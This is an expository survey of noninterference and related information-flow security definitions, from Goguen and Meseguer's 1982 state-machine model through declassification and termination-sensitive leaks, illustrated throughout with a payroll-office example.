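# Noninterference and information-flow properties as stand-ins for outcomes in the world

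## What does noninterference say?

Noninterference is a property from computer security. A system has it when nothing one group of users does through the system affects what another group sees of it. Researchers use it mainly to reason about secrets. If the part of a system that handles secrets doesn't affect the public part, nobody can learn a secret by watching the public part. A later version applies the same idea to single programs and requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs.

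A firm's payroll program holds every employee's salary. A clerk uses the program to update addresses and print labels for payslip envelopes, and the firm does not want the clerk to find out what anyone earns. That wish is about the world, and a colleague could defeat it by telling the clerk someone's salary. "The labels come out the same whatever the salaries are" is a claim about the program, which an engineer could check from the code alone.

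An *artifact property* is a property that people can state and check by looking only at the system, such as the claim about the labels. A *consequence requirement* concerns what happens in the world once somebody uses the system, such as the requirement that the clerk not learn the salaries. An artifact property is a *surrogate* for a consequence requirement if it implies that requirement under stated assumptions. Noninterference is a candidate surrogate for secrecy, and the case of the talkative colleague shows why the assumptions have to be stated.

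### The definition of 1982

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) named noninterference and gave its first general definition in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They complained that researchers had presented many "security models" without explaining what a security model was. They proposed separating the policy, which lists who must not affect whom, from a mathematical model of the system. Verifying security then means proving that the model satisfies the policy.

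Their model is an ordinary state machine, and it has these parts:

- a set of users;
- a set of states, where a state is everything the machine holds at one moment (files, messages, programs);
- a set of commands that users can issue;
- a function *do*, which takes a state, a user and a command and gives the next state;
- a function *out*, which takes a state and a user and gives what that user sees, for instance the contents of a screen;
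- an initial state.

A history is a finite sequence of user-command pairs. Running a history *w* from the initial state brings the machine to a final state, and applying *out* to that state gives what a user *u* sees, written *view(w, u)*.

Next comes an operation on histories. For a group of users *G*, let *P(w)* be the history *w* with every command by a member of *G* struck out and the rest left in order. Later authors call this purging. Group *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if, for every history *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

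*view(w, u) = view(P(w), u)*.

In words, the members of *G′* see exactly what they would have seen had the members of *G* never typed anything.

In the payroll system, let *G* contain only the payroll officer and *G′* only the clerk. Ada's salary starts at zero and her address is blank. Four commands follow:

*w* = (officer, set Ada's salary to 5,200), (clerk, set Ada's address to Mill Lane), (officer, raise Ada's salary by 300), (clerk, print Ada's label)

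Striking out the officer's commands leaves two:

*P(w)* = (clerk, set Ada's address to Mill Lane), (clerk, print Ada's label)

The machine ends in different states, since the full history leaves a salary of 5,500 in storage and the purged one leaves zero. The definition permits that. Only the clerk's screen has to match, and whether it does depends on how the firm built the system. Here are three possible designs:

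| What the label carries | Clerk's screen after *w* | Clerk's screen after *P(w)* |
|---|---|---|
| name and address | Ada, Mill Lane | Ada, Mill Lane |
| also "registered post" if the salary exceeds 5,000 | Ada, Mill Lane, registered post | Ada, Mill Lane |
| also the number of commands issued so far | Ada, Mill Lane, 4 | Ada, Mill Lane, 2 |

A design violates noninterference if it fails on even one history. The design with the registered-post mark fails on this one, even though no salary figure ever appears on a label. The design with the command counter fails too, which may look harsh, since the clerk learns only that somebody else has been at work. But this form of noninterference requires hiding even the fact that the officer did something. The plain label passes on this history, but to satisfy the definition it must pass on every history, including those that no real officer and clerk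 would ever produce.

Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) describes the test as an experiment. The clerk issues a command, looks at the result, and tries to tell from it whether the machine has processed the full history or the purged one. The system is secure if no such experiment can succeed.

The relation is one-way. The clerk's new address for Ada may appear on the officer's screen, as a firm would want. Goguen and Meseguer build larger policies out of many such one-way assertions. For military classification, with levels such as unclassified, secret and top secret, the policy is that users at or above a given level do not interfere with users at any lower one. They can also strike out particular commands instead of particular users. If the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a file do not interfere with some user,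 and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since.

Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that their approach does not cover user authentication or the inferences people draw by combining information they were allowed to have. They also note that users can presumably get information in ways outside the system, which they do not try to model.

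### High and low variables

The 1982 definition requires the officer's actions to be hidden, but it doesn't protect data that nobody entered by command, because purging removes commands and leaves the initial state unchanged. In the payroll case, if Ada's salary was already in the machine at the start, it is there in both the full run and the purged run, so a system that printed it on every label would pass the test. Von Oheimb similarly argues that most practical systems revolve around stored state, and that the flow of information held in that state often matters at least as much as whether actions are visible.

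The version for programs starts from stored data. It gives each variable one of two labels, *high* for secret and *low* for visible to the observer. (Security researchers also use a pair of labels like this for untrusted and trusted data.) A memory is an assignment of values to all the variables. Two memories are *low-equivalent* if they agree on every low variable, however much they differ on the high ones. For a deterministic program, meaning one whose result the starting memory fixes completely, Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives the definition that he had earlier worked out with Dennis Volpano and Cynthia Irvine. Write σ₁ ~ σ₂ for low-equivalence. A program *c* satisfies noninterference if, for all memories σ₁ and σ₂:

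if σ₁ ~ σ₂, and *c* turns σ₁ into σ₁′ and σ₂ into σ₂′, then σ₁′ ~ σ₂′.

A program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start with the same public data but different secrets end with the same public data. This definition applies only when both runs finish, so it doesn't cover anything an observer might learn from a run that hangs.

Chong and Guo (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, trace this formulation to Ellis Cohen's 1976 work, which predates the name "noninterference". Cohen called an output strongly dependent on an input if two runs that differ only in that input can produce different values for the output. Noninterference means that no low output strongly depends on a high input.

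The definition compares two runs because checking whether the secret appears in the output of a single run can both flag harmless functions and miss leaks. *Noninterference*, a course text with machine-checked proofs, gives an example of each error. One function computes its public output by adding 1 to the public input and never uses the secret. With public input 0 and secret 1, the public output is 1, which equals the secret, so the single-run test wrongly flags the function. Another function outputs the secret plus 1. Its output never equals the secret, so the test passes it, even though anyone can recover the secret by subtracting 1. Comparing two runs classifies both functions correctly.

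The same text proves that a function satisfies noninterference exactly when it splits into two parts, one that computes the public output from the public input alone and one that computes the secret output from both inputs. One direction of the proof constructs the first part by running the function with any dummy secret and keeping only the public output, which is the same as with the real secret. In the payroll example, someone without the salary file could therefore print the labels correctly.

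Goguen and Meseguer's definition and Smith's are two of many related definitions. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the ones used for formally verified systems. They found that the specifications differed, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what the proofs mean for security. A claim that a system "satisfies noninterference" is therefore incomplete until we know which inputs vary and which outputs have to stay the same.

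### Direct leaks, implicit leaks and harmless programs

Let `h` be a high variable and `l` a low one. The shortest insecure program is a direct leak, also called an explicit flow:

`l := h`

Two runs of the program both start with `l` at 0, but `h` starts at 5,200 in the first and 5,201 in the second. The starting memories are low-equivalent, but the final memories are not, because `l` ends at 5,200 in the first run and 5,201 in the second.

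A program can also leak without ever copying the secret. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, gave the standard example, here with the variables renamed and with `h` either 0 or 1:

`l := 1; if h = 0 then l := 0`

Both assignments put a non-secret constant into `l`, yet `l` ends up equal to `h`. If `h` is 0, the branch runs and sets `l` to 0. If `h` is 1, the branch does not run and `l` stays 1. Denning and Denning call this an implicit flow, in which information travels through the choice of which instructions run.

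When `h` is 1, the leak happens through an instruction that did not run. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, use a program of this kind to explain why monitors that check each assignment as it occurs can miss leaks. On that run the monitor has no suspicious assignment to check, but the observer still learns the secret. Whether the program leaks depends on what it would have done with another secret, which a record of one run does not contain.

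An implicit flow can carry much more than one bit. Smith describes a program that writes a 1 into an array of zeros, at the position given by the secret. It then scans the array with a public counter and copies the counter into a low variable when it finds the 1. If the secret is 37, the low variable ends at 37, even though the program never assigned the secret to a low variable.

On the other side are programs that mention a secret, and even branch on it, without leaking it. In the payroll program, let `slips` (the number of payslips printed) be low, and let `salary` and `tax` be high:

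`slips := slips + 1; if salary > 5000 then tax := salary * 0.4 else tax := salary * 0.2`

Two runs that start with `slips` at 40 both end with it at 41. The salary decides which branch runs, but the branches change only `tax`, which the clerk cannot see. The assignment `h := l` also satisfies noninterference, because it copies in the permitted direction. So does `if h > 5000 then l := 7 else l := 7`, which writes to a low variable under a secret condition but assigns it the same value either way.

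The program `l := h; l := 0` is a more awkward case. The low variable briefly holds the secret before the program overwrites it. The final memories agree, so the program satisfies the definition. Chong and Guo point out that the definition concerns only external behaviour, so a violation at an intermediate step does not count against the whole program. Accepting the program is right if the observer sees nothing until it finishes, but not if the observer can read `l` between the two assignments.

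### The difference from access control

Most systems protect secrets by access control, which is a set of rules about who may read or write which file. The payroll firm would deny the clerk access to the salary file but grant it to the payroll program, which needs the file to calculate pay. If the program then prints each salary on the label, the clerk learns the salaries without any rule being broken, because the program is allowed to read the file and the clerk is allowed to read the label.

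Smith's example is a tax program that a user downloads from a vendor. The program needs the user's financial records to fill in the return, and it also needs to send the vendor billing information. The user cannot tell from file permissions whether the billing message has income figures hidden in it. Inspecting the message may not help either, since a program can disguise what it sends. Encryption protects data in transit but does not control what the recipient's program does after decrypting it. Sabelfeld and Myers observe that granting access only to programs that will not leak would make access control sufficient. But identifying those programs is the problem that information-flow analysis is meant to solve.

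Rushby proves that access control guarantees noninterference under certain conditions. Some concern the mechanism. What a user sees, and any new value that a user's command writes, must depend only on locations that the user may read, and a command may change only locations that its user may write. The other conditions tie the access rules to the policy. If one user may influence another, the second must be able to read everything the first can. If one user can write to a location that another can read, the policy must allow the first to influence the second. Rushby included the conditions on the mechanism because earlier access-control models had not defined "observe" and "alter" precisely, so a perverse system could follow the rules as written and still be plainly insecure. The influential model of David Bell and Leonard LaPadula did not treat the tables that recorded permissions as protected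 objects, and two of its published rules for changing those tables allowed information to leak through them.

Enforcing such conditions can block harmless output. Denning and Denning describe early systems that let a process write to a file only if everything the process could read was allowed to flow there, even when the output depended on just a few of the inputs. Under a rule like that, a payroll program with access to the salaries could write nothing for the clerk, not even an address label. Noninterference for programs allows the label as long as its text is the same for every possible salary.

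## Why can a property of a program settle a fact about the world?

The firm wants the clerk not to find out what Ada earns. Showing that a property of the payroll program ensures this requires premises about the world as well as about the program. For noninterference, the argument is short and doesn't depend on predicting what the clerk will do with the labels.

### Specifications and requirements

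Software engineers face the same gap whenever they build something for a purpose outside the computer. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, give a general scheme for crossing it. They separate the machine, meaning the computer and its program, from the environment in which it will run. A requirement *R* describes what the customer wants to be true in the environment. A specification *S* describes how the machine behaves where it meets the environment. The developers also need *E*, a set of facts about the environment that hold however the machine behaves. Their task is to show that

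*S, E ⊢ R*,

which means that the requirement follows logically from the specification and the environment facts together. Zave and Jackson later used the term *domain assumption* for a statement that belongs in *E*, according to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. In the vocabulary used so far, *S* is an artifact property, *R* is a consequence requirement, and *S* is a surrogate for *R* as long as *E* holds.

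Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The program gets a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It gets no signal when someone enters, and it can't make anyone pay. So they turn to facts about the turnstile. Visitors must push the barrier before they can enter, nobody can push a locked barrier, and hydraulic damping keeps pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. From these facts they derive the rule that once the number of pushes equals the number of coins, the program must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds. If the damping wears out and visitors can push 300 milliseconds apart, a program that locks after 700 milliseconds still obeys its specification, but visitors can enter without paying.

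For noninterference, *S* is the claim that high inputs do not affect low outputs, and *R* is the requirement that nobody learn the secret through the system. We still need to determine what *E* must contain.

### The bridging argument

The argument has two premises:

- With the low inputs held fixed, the low output does not depend on the secret.
- The rest of the world depends on the secret only through the low output.

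It follows that nothing that happens later in the world depends on the secret. The premise about the low output is noninterference, and it is the only premise about the program.

People's reactions are uncertain, so it helps to put the argument in terms of probability. Let *h* be the secret, *o* the low output and *w* any later event, such as the clerk gossiping about Ada's pay. Keep the low inputs fixed throughout. The three form a chain, *h → o → w*, in which the secret can make a difference to the event only by way of the output. For someone who already has the output, the secret then adds nothing to a prediction of the event, so P(*w* | *o*, *h*) = P(*w* | *o*). Noninterference gives P(*o* | *h*) = P(*o*). Summing over all possible outputs,

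P(*w* | *h*) = Σ P(*w* | *o*, *h*) P(*o* | *h*) = Σ P(*w* | *o*) P(*o*) = P(*w*).

The event is exactly as likely with one secret as with another.

Suppose the clerk gossips with probability 0.6 after seeing a registered-post mark and 0.1 after seeing a plain label. If the program prints the mark for salaries above 5,000, the chance of gossip is 0.6 when Ada earns more than that and 0.1 when she earns less. If the program prints only plain labels, the chance is 0.1 whatever she earns. A more talkative clerk who sees only plain labels might gossip with probability 0.9, but that probability would still not depend on Ada's salary.

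The proof represents the clerk's habits as P(*w* | *o*) and holds whatever value that term has. An engineer doesn't need to know whether the clerk sells the labels, publishes them or hands them to a statistician, whereas the turnstile's designers had to know about the 760 milliseconds. Most specifications are like the turnstile's, because they are meant to bring about a particular state of affairs, and whether they succeed depends on how the environment responds. Noninterference instead rules out a difference between two cases. If the environment receives the same thing in both, it has nothing to respond to differently. So *E* doesn't have to include facts about how people behave, only facts about the routes by which the secret could reach them.

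### How the premises fail

Applied to a real system, the argument relies on four assumptions about those routes:

- The observation model, which is the engineer's list of what the observer can see, leaves nothing out.
- The secret enters the system only through inputs that the engineer has labelled high.
- The model that the engineer checked matches the system that the firm runs.
- No other path connects the secret to the observer.

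Goguen and Meseguer explicitly assumed that their output function contained all the information that the system gives its users. In real systems, some of that information is easy to overlook. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, mentions operating-system messages about available storage and the status of devices, which secret activity can affect and which most organisations tolerate. In the payroll office, the officer might save a large file of bonus calculations and fill the disk, so that the clerk gets a "disk full" warning. If the engineer's list of outputs contained only the text of the labels, the proof is still correct even though the clerk has learned that the officer was busy. Such lists also tend to omit running time.

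McLean also gives an example in which the secret is never an input. A machine generates secret cryptographic keys from a public seed. It has no high inputs to vary, so it trivially satisfies noninterference, even if someone attaches a public screen that displays every key. McLean's remedy is to count the key-generating program itself as a high input. Swapping in a different program then changes what the screen displays, so the leak counts as a violation. The remedy also covers cases such as an expensive marketing analysis of public data, where the secret lies in the processing.

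A correct proof about a model may not apply to the running system if the two differ. Goguen and Meseguer warned that, besides verifying the design, someone must verify that the code satisfies it, including in how the code handles interrupts and memory maps. A memory map determines which part of the physical memory each program uses. The payroll design might put the label printer and the salary table in separate memory, but if a faulty map on the real machine gives them the same block, salary figures can end up on the labels.

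The colleague who tells the clerk Ada's salary is the simplest example of another path. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes a subtler one, which leaves the system and comes back in. In this example, the secret is a visitor's search history and the low output is the advertisement that Google shows. If Google chooses advertisements only by advertisers' bids, which are low inputs, it satisfies noninterference. But if Google also passes the search history to an advertiser, who raises a bid because of it, the visitor sees a different advertisement. Noninterference compares runs in which the bids are the same, so Google on its own still satisfies it. The larger system made up of Google and the advertiser violates it.

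This is why the choice of what to count as "the system" matters so much, and that choice cannot be made by proving a theorem. Goguen and Meseguer set out four stages of work: determine a community of users' security needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system the community uses, and verify that the model satisfies the requirement. They described only the verification as purely mathematical. The disk-full warning and the faulty memory map come from errors in modelling, and the key generator comes from an error in expressing the requirement. Goguen and Meseguer excluded what users learn outside the system, so none of the four stages covers the talkative colleague. They thought the users ultimately had to be satisfied that the system was secure enough for their purposes.

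### Noninterference as the absence of a causal effect

The phrase "depends on" in the bridging argument can describe either a cause or a mere correlation. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues proved that the causal reading is the right one for noninterference. They use Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which a model consists of variables and equations that determine some variables from others. To test whether *X* affects *Y*, one deletes the equation for *X*, sets *X* to one value and then to another, and compares the resulting probabilities for *Y*. If the probabilities differ for some pair of values, *X* affects *Y*.

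They translate a system into such a model, with variables for the high input, the low input and the low output at each moment. Their theorem is that the system violates noninterference exactly when there is some sequence of low inputs such that, with those held fixed, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs. (They prove it for systems that may behave randomly, using a version of noninterference that compares the probabilities of outputs.)

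One practical benefit is that people who cannot see a program's code can look for leaks the way medical researchers look for the effects of a drug. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on inputs and outputs can report a leak without risk of error, since a system that ignored its inputs could have produced the same outputs by coincidence. A randomised trial makes such a coincidence improbable. The researcher randomly assigns different personal information to many separate interactions with a website, then tests whether the advertisements differ between the groups by more than chance would explain. In an earlier experiment that they review, Sweeney found that searches for characteristically black names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white names. Experiments like these can provide strong evidence of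 a flow, but the bridging argument requires noninterference. Tschantz and colleagues left detecting noninterference to future work, and establishing it generally requires someone to examine the system from the inside.

McLean had trouble with causation in 1990, when he tried to define security by statistics alone. One candidate definition required the low values at each moment to be statistically independent of the high values a moment earlier. His counterexample is a system with strict auditing, where a program may write a value to a low file only after writing the same value to a high audit file. This rule prevents anyone from crashing the system before it has recorded their work. The audit file therefore predicts the low file perfectly, yet McLean sees no breach, because the user's own low-level action causes both entries. He concluded that a breach requires a causal dependency as well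 as a statistical one. He then proposed comparing predictions of low values based on their entire history, with and without the history of high values. This may handle the audit file, but McLean did not claim it would handle more elaborate cases.

Pearl's test gives a more exact answer for the audit file, but the answer depends on a detail that McLean's description doesn't specify. Suppose somebody alters the audit entry just before the program writes to the low file. If the program just makes the two writes in order, the low file comes out the same, so the audit file has no effect on it. If the program first reads the audit entry back and stops unless it finds the right value, the alteration blocks the low write, and anyone who can alter audit entries could send signals to low users.

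The causal intuition can also expose a faulty definition. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) examines policies that let secrets out only through go-betweens. Imagine two departments, each of which may speak only to its own press officer, and a reporter who may hear only from the two press officers. If information travels only by those routes, the reporter should know nothing about the departments that the press officers could not work out by pooling what they know. Van der Meyden constructed a system that breaks this rule but satisfies Haigh and Young's well-known definition for such policies. The reporter's screen can show which department acted first, but each press officer knows only that their own department acted, so even together they cannot work out the order. Van der Meyden proposed stricter definitions, which limit what anyone can see to what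 the permitted routes could have carried.

### What the observer knows already

Suppose the payslip label also shows Ada's job grade, a low input that the clerk types in. Half of the staff are in grade 3 and earn 3,000, the other half are in grade 7 and earn 5,200, and the pay scale is posted on a noticeboard. Before seeing a label, the clerk would have thought either salary equally likely for Ada, but after reading "grade 7", the clerk is certain that she earns 5,200.

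The program nevertheless satisfies noninterference. If an engineer changes the salary in Ada's file to 3,000, the program will produce the same label, with "grade 7" still on it. The clerk knows the salary because grade and salary go together in the firm and the clerk had seen the scale. This is inference from authorised information, which Goguen and Meseguer excluded. The label is independent of the salary once the grade is fixed, but not across the staff as a whole, which is why the proof had to hold the low inputs fixed.

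So "the system does not cause the observer to learn the secret" and "the observer does not know the secret" are separate claims. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace a long-running dispute to a confusion of this kind. Differential privacy limits how far one person's data can change a published result, and in its strictest setting it coincides with noninterference. Researchers disagreed about whether the guarantee assumes that different people's data are unrelated. Tschantz, Sen and Datta consider a mother and son who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Her condition affects his, so the published result can carry information about her through both their answers. Differential privacy limits the effect of each answer without assuming that their data are unrelated. But because the mother's actual condition can affect the result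 through both answers, its effect may be up to twice that limit.

The same distinction exists in the payroll office between the figure in Ada's file and her actual salary. Noninterference concerns changes to the figure in the file. People may also be able to infer her actual salary from her job grade, car or address, and no property of the label program can prevent that. Tschantz, Sen and Datta point out that examining the system alone can settle the causal claim, while a claim about correlation also requires knowing how the inputs are distributed.

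A person can know something about a secret because of information that flowed only in the permitted direction. In another of McLean's examples, a low user enters a number, and the system displays it to a high user, who must then enter a different one. The low user now knows one number that the high user did not choose. Under Sutherland's 1986 definition, *nondeducibility*, information flows whenever a low observation rules out some high value, so this system is insecure. McLean regards it as secure because the information went from the low user to the high user.

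Halpern and O'Neill's *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* defends the other approach, which defines secrecy by what the observer knows. Its strictest definition requires that the observer can never rule out any state the other party might be in. Halpern and O'Neill relate this to Shannon's 1949 definition for ciphers, which requires the observer's probability for a secret event to be the same before and after using the system. These definitions come closer to what the payroll firm probably has in mind, but Halpern and O'Neill acknowledge that the strictest is too strong for almost any imaginable system. If both parties can see a clock, for example, the observer can rule out any state in which the other party sees a different time. They offer weaker versions, including one that protects only selected facts about the other party. To apply any of these definitions to the payroll office, an engineer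 would still have to describe which grades go with which salaries. And if the firm doesn't want the clerk to know what Ada earns, it will have to take the grade off the label or the pay scale off the noticeboard.

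## What does an attacker learn from a system's outputs?

The clerk in the payroll office sees only one run of the program and can't compare it with another. The clerk can only ask which salaries would have produced the labels that came out. Some researchers define security by what an attacker can infer in this way. *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) defines an attacker's knowledge as the set of secret inputs that are still possible given what the attacker has observed.

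### Which secrets remain possible

The attacker in their model knows the program's code and the starting values of the low variables, and sees each assignment to a low variable as it happens. For a program *c*, low starting values *l* and a sequence of observations *o*, the attacker's knowledge is

*k(c, l, o)* = the set of starting memories that agree with *l* and from which *c* can produce *o*.

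Their example is the program `l := h1 + h2`, where the attacker sees `l` become 10. Suppose both secrets are whole numbers from 1 to 9. Before the run, 81 pairs are possible. Afterwards, only nine are left: (1, 9), (2, 8) and so on up to (9, 1). The attacker still can't tell what either number is. If the program then reveals that `h1` is greater than 5, four pairs remain.

A larger set means that the attacker knows less. As the run goes on, the set can only shrink or stay the same, because a memory that could not have produced the first three observations could not have produced the first four either.

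Askarov and Sabelfeld prove that a program satisfies noninterference exactly when observing it never shrinks this set. If the program satisfies noninterference, all memories with the same low values lead to the same observations, so the attacker can't rule any of them out. If it violates noninterference, two such memories lead to different observations, and seeing the observations from one rules out the other. The two-run test from the payroll example is therefore equivalent to the claim that the clerk can't rule out any salary from the labels.

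However, both sides of the theorem cover only runs that finish. The attacker starts with the set of memories from which the program finishes, so whatever the attacker learns from the fact that the program finished doesn't count as shrinkage.

### Gradual release

Many programs have to reveal something about their secrets. The payroll firm might want to publish its total wage bill, but doing so violates noninterference because the total depends on every salary. Security researchers call such a deliberate release *declassification*. Askarov and Sabelfeld mark each release in the program with a `declassify` command. Their condition, gradual release, requires that the attacker's set shrink only at those commands. For a program with no `declassify` commands, gradual release is equivalent to noninterference.

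The following program satisfies gradual release:

`l := declassify(h); l := h`

The `declassify` command shrinks the set to a single value, as the programmer intended. The next assignment copies the secret without permission, but the attacker already knows the secret by then, so the set doesn't change. Several other definitions count this program as insecure, because they check each step as though new secrets might have arrived since the previous one.

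This program violates gradual release:

`h1 := h2; h2 := 0; l1 := declassify(h2); h2 := h1; l2 := h2`

The program saves the secret `h2` in `h1`, overwrites `h2` with zero, declassifies the zero, then restores the secret and copies it into a low variable. The attacker learns nothing at the `declassify` command, since the value there is always zero, and learns the whole secret at the last assignment, where no release should occur. A policy that specified only that `h2` may be released, and not where, would allow this program.

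Gradual release restricts where a program releases information but not how much. If a programmer meant to publish only a tax band but wrote `declassify(salary)` by mistake, the program would still satisfy gradual release. Other declassification policies limit what information a program can release.

Askarov and Sabelfeld also apply the idea to encryption. A distributor can send out an encrypted film early and release the key on the day of the premiere, which is when viewers' knowledge may change. Declassifying a value is equivalent to encrypting it with a fresh key and releasing that key immediately.

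### Secrecy among several agents

Halpern and O'Neill also define secrecy by what an observer can rule out, and their definitions apply to systems with any number of agents. An agent's local state contains everything the agent has access to, such as messages, keys or a clock reading. A run describes every agent's local state at each moment. An agent considers possible any moment, in any run, at which the agent's local state is the same as it is now, and knows a fact if it is true at all of those moments. Total secrecy, the strictest of their definitions, requires that any local state of the observer can occur together with any local state of the other agent.

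Total secrecy is a case of nondeducibility, which Sutherland defined with a set of possible worlds and two functions, *g* for what the observer sees in each world and *h* for what the other party has. No information flows if, for any worlds *w* and *w′*, there is a world *w″* with

*g(w″) = g(w)* and *h(w″) = h(w′)*.

This means that any observation can occur with any secret. Halpern and O'Neill define the worlds as the moments of all the runs, and their two functions return local states.

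Swapping *g* and *h* leaves Sutherland's condition unchanged, which looks like a defect because it suggests that hiding the officer's work from the clerk also requires hiding the clerk's work from the officer. Suppose the officer's screen shows the address the clerk has just typed for Ada. The clerk can rule out every state in which the officer's screen shows a different address, so total secrecy fails even though no salary has leaked. Halpern and O'Neill solve this by applying the condition only to the part of the officer's state that needs protection. If *h* returns just the salaries, the condition requires every address to be compatible with every salary, and the officer can still read addresses.

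Two weaker versions of total secrecy allow for clocks. Under *synchronous secrecy*, the observer may know the time but cannot rule out any state that the other agent could be in at that time. Under *run-based secrecy*, as far as the observer knows, each of the other agent's states might occur at some point in the current run, past, present or future. The two are equivalent if both agents always know the time and never forget anything.

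Halpern and O'Neill use this framework to relate definitions that other researchers had stated quite differently. Separability, for instance, is essentially synchronous secrecy for systems described by their inputs and outputs over time. They treat generalised noninterference, nondeducibility on strategies and a probabilistic form of noninterference in the same way. They also prove that total secrecy holds exactly when the observer never knows any fact that depends only on the other agent's state, apart from facts that are true throughout the system. A designer can weaken this requirement by listing the facts to keep secret, and can declassify a fact by taking it off the list.

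### What the attacker can see

Which secrets an attacker can rule out depends on what the attacker observes. The program `l := h; l := 0`, for example, leaks `h` only to someone who can read `l` between the two assignments. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011) represents an attacker's power by a function that takes a point in a run and returns what the attacker has observed up to then. For the strongest attacker it returns every internal step, and for a very weak one it returns only the latest output. Noninterference then requires that, at every point of every run, every possible secret is compatible with the public inputs and what the attacker has observed.

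An attacker can also observe whether a run finishes. Smith's definition covers only pairs of runs that both finish, which makes its guarantee *termination-insensitive*. Programmers have usually defended such guarantees by arguing that, because a run either finishes or doesn't, a program such as `(if h = 0 then loop forever); l := 0` leaks at most one bit per run.

Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that the defence fails for programs that produce output as they run. Their counterexample counts upwards from zero:

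`for i = 0 to max: output i; if i = h then loop forever`

If `h` is 5,200, the program outputs the numbers from 0 to 5,200 and then nothing more, so the attacker learns the secret from the last number. Yet each output is just the value of a public counter, and the branch that depends on the secret doesn't assign or output anything. Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, which check information flow in Java, Caml and Ada programs respectively, all accept programs like this. The one-bit argument doesn't hold here because the attacker learns after every output whether there is another one.

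Askarov and colleagues then showed that such tools may let an attacker learn something from the fact that there is a next output, but guarantee that its value reveals nothing more. In a deterministic program, this means the outputs so far leave only one possible next output, and the run either produces it or goes silent.

This limits how fast the secret can leak. Suppose the secret has *N* bits and the attacker waits for at most *t* outputs. The run can stop producing output after any number from 0 to *t* − 1, or it can reach *t*, so the attacker can distinguish at most *t* + 1 outcomes. Identifying every possible secret requires 2^*N* distinguishable outcomes, so *t* must be at least 2^*N* − 1. No program that satisfies the guarantee can reliably leak its secret faster than the counting program does. If all secrets are equally likely, watching *t* outputs raises the attacker's chance of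 guessing correctly by at most *t*/2^*N*. For a 128-bit key and a million outputs, that bound is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

The bound is reassuring for keys but not for salaries. In an experiment on a 3 GHz machine, Askarov and colleagues leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. They estimated that leaking a credit card number, at about 50 bits, would take 18½ days. Leaking a monthly salary below 10,000 would take at most 10,000 outputs. The bound on guessing also doesn't apply if some salaries are much more common than others.

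*Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (Bay and Askarov, 2020) offers a way to limit these leaks without banning them. Its motivating example is a web page that embeds a news widget from another company. The widget waits for a server that may never reply, and whether it contacts the server depends on a secret counter. A guarantee that counts every such delay as a leak would rule out the widget, but a termination-insensitive guarantee for the whole page would let malicious code use the counting trick.

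Bay and Askarov make the strict guarantee the default and let a programmer mark blocks of code whose completion may become public. An attacker who learns that a marked block has finished is allowed to rule out the secrets for which the program would have got stuck, but no others. The programmer also has to grant the block authority over the secrets involved, so untrusted code can't mark its own blocks at will. In effect, this treats a termination leak as a kind of declassification. Bay and Askarov show that a fairly standard run-time monitor can enforce the rule.

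### Attackers who supply inputs or run the program again

An attacker may also choose a program's public inputs instead of only watching it run. In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld consider an analyst who queries a medical database, and so can run the same program on the same secrets as often as they like with different public inputs. Each run leaves a set of secrets consistent with what the attacker observed, and the attacker's knowledge after many runs is the intersection of those sets. Birgisson and Sabelfeld assume the attacker can tell when a run never finishes, since in practice a time-out reveals it.

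Their example is `while h = l do skip`, where `h` is the secret and the attacker chooses `l`. The program hangs if the guess is right and finishes if it is wrong. A single wrong guess rules out only one value, but an attacker who tries every value will learn the secret, even though the program satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference. For a secret between 0 and 255, this can take 255 runs. The program `while h & l do skip`, where `&` compares the two numbers bit by bit, leaks the secret faster. By setting `l` to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the attacker tests one bit at a time and needs only eight runs.

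Using a Jif program of this kind, Birgisson and Sabelfeld leaked about one bit per second on an ordinary desktop, enough to extract a credit card number within a minute. The estimate of 18½ days for the counting program was for an attacker who watches a single run and has no useful input to give.

If a program satisfies noninterference with termination counted as an observation, an attacker learns nothing by rerunning it, because no run rules out any possible secret. Programmers find that condition hard to meet, because the simplest ways of enforcing it forbid any loop whose length depends on a secret. Birgisson and Sabelfeld instead forbid only loops whose condition mixes secret data with data the attacker controls. This allows the loop `while h do skip`, from which an attacker learns whether `h` is zero and nothing more, even after a thousand runs. Birgisson and Sabelfeld call a program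 *k*-bit secure if all possible reruns can sort equally likely secrets into at most 2^*k* groups, and they designed their checker to allow one bit beyond what the policy releases.

An attacker may also supply inputs while the program runs, with more secrets arriving in between. In *Assuming You Know*, Chudnov and Naumann handle this by defining the attacker's knowledge after each output as the set of all whole sequences of public and secret inputs that would have looked the same to the attacker.

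### Attackers who forget

Halpern and O'Neill recommend proving secrecy for agents who remember everything instead of trusting them to forget important facts. This is the cautious choice for noninterference, since someone who remembers more can rule out at least as much. Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, found that considering only agents with perfect memory isn't enough when the security policy changes during a run. They require that an attacker learn only what the current policy permits. Because they define learning as a change in knowledge, an attacker can learn a secret again only after forgetting it.

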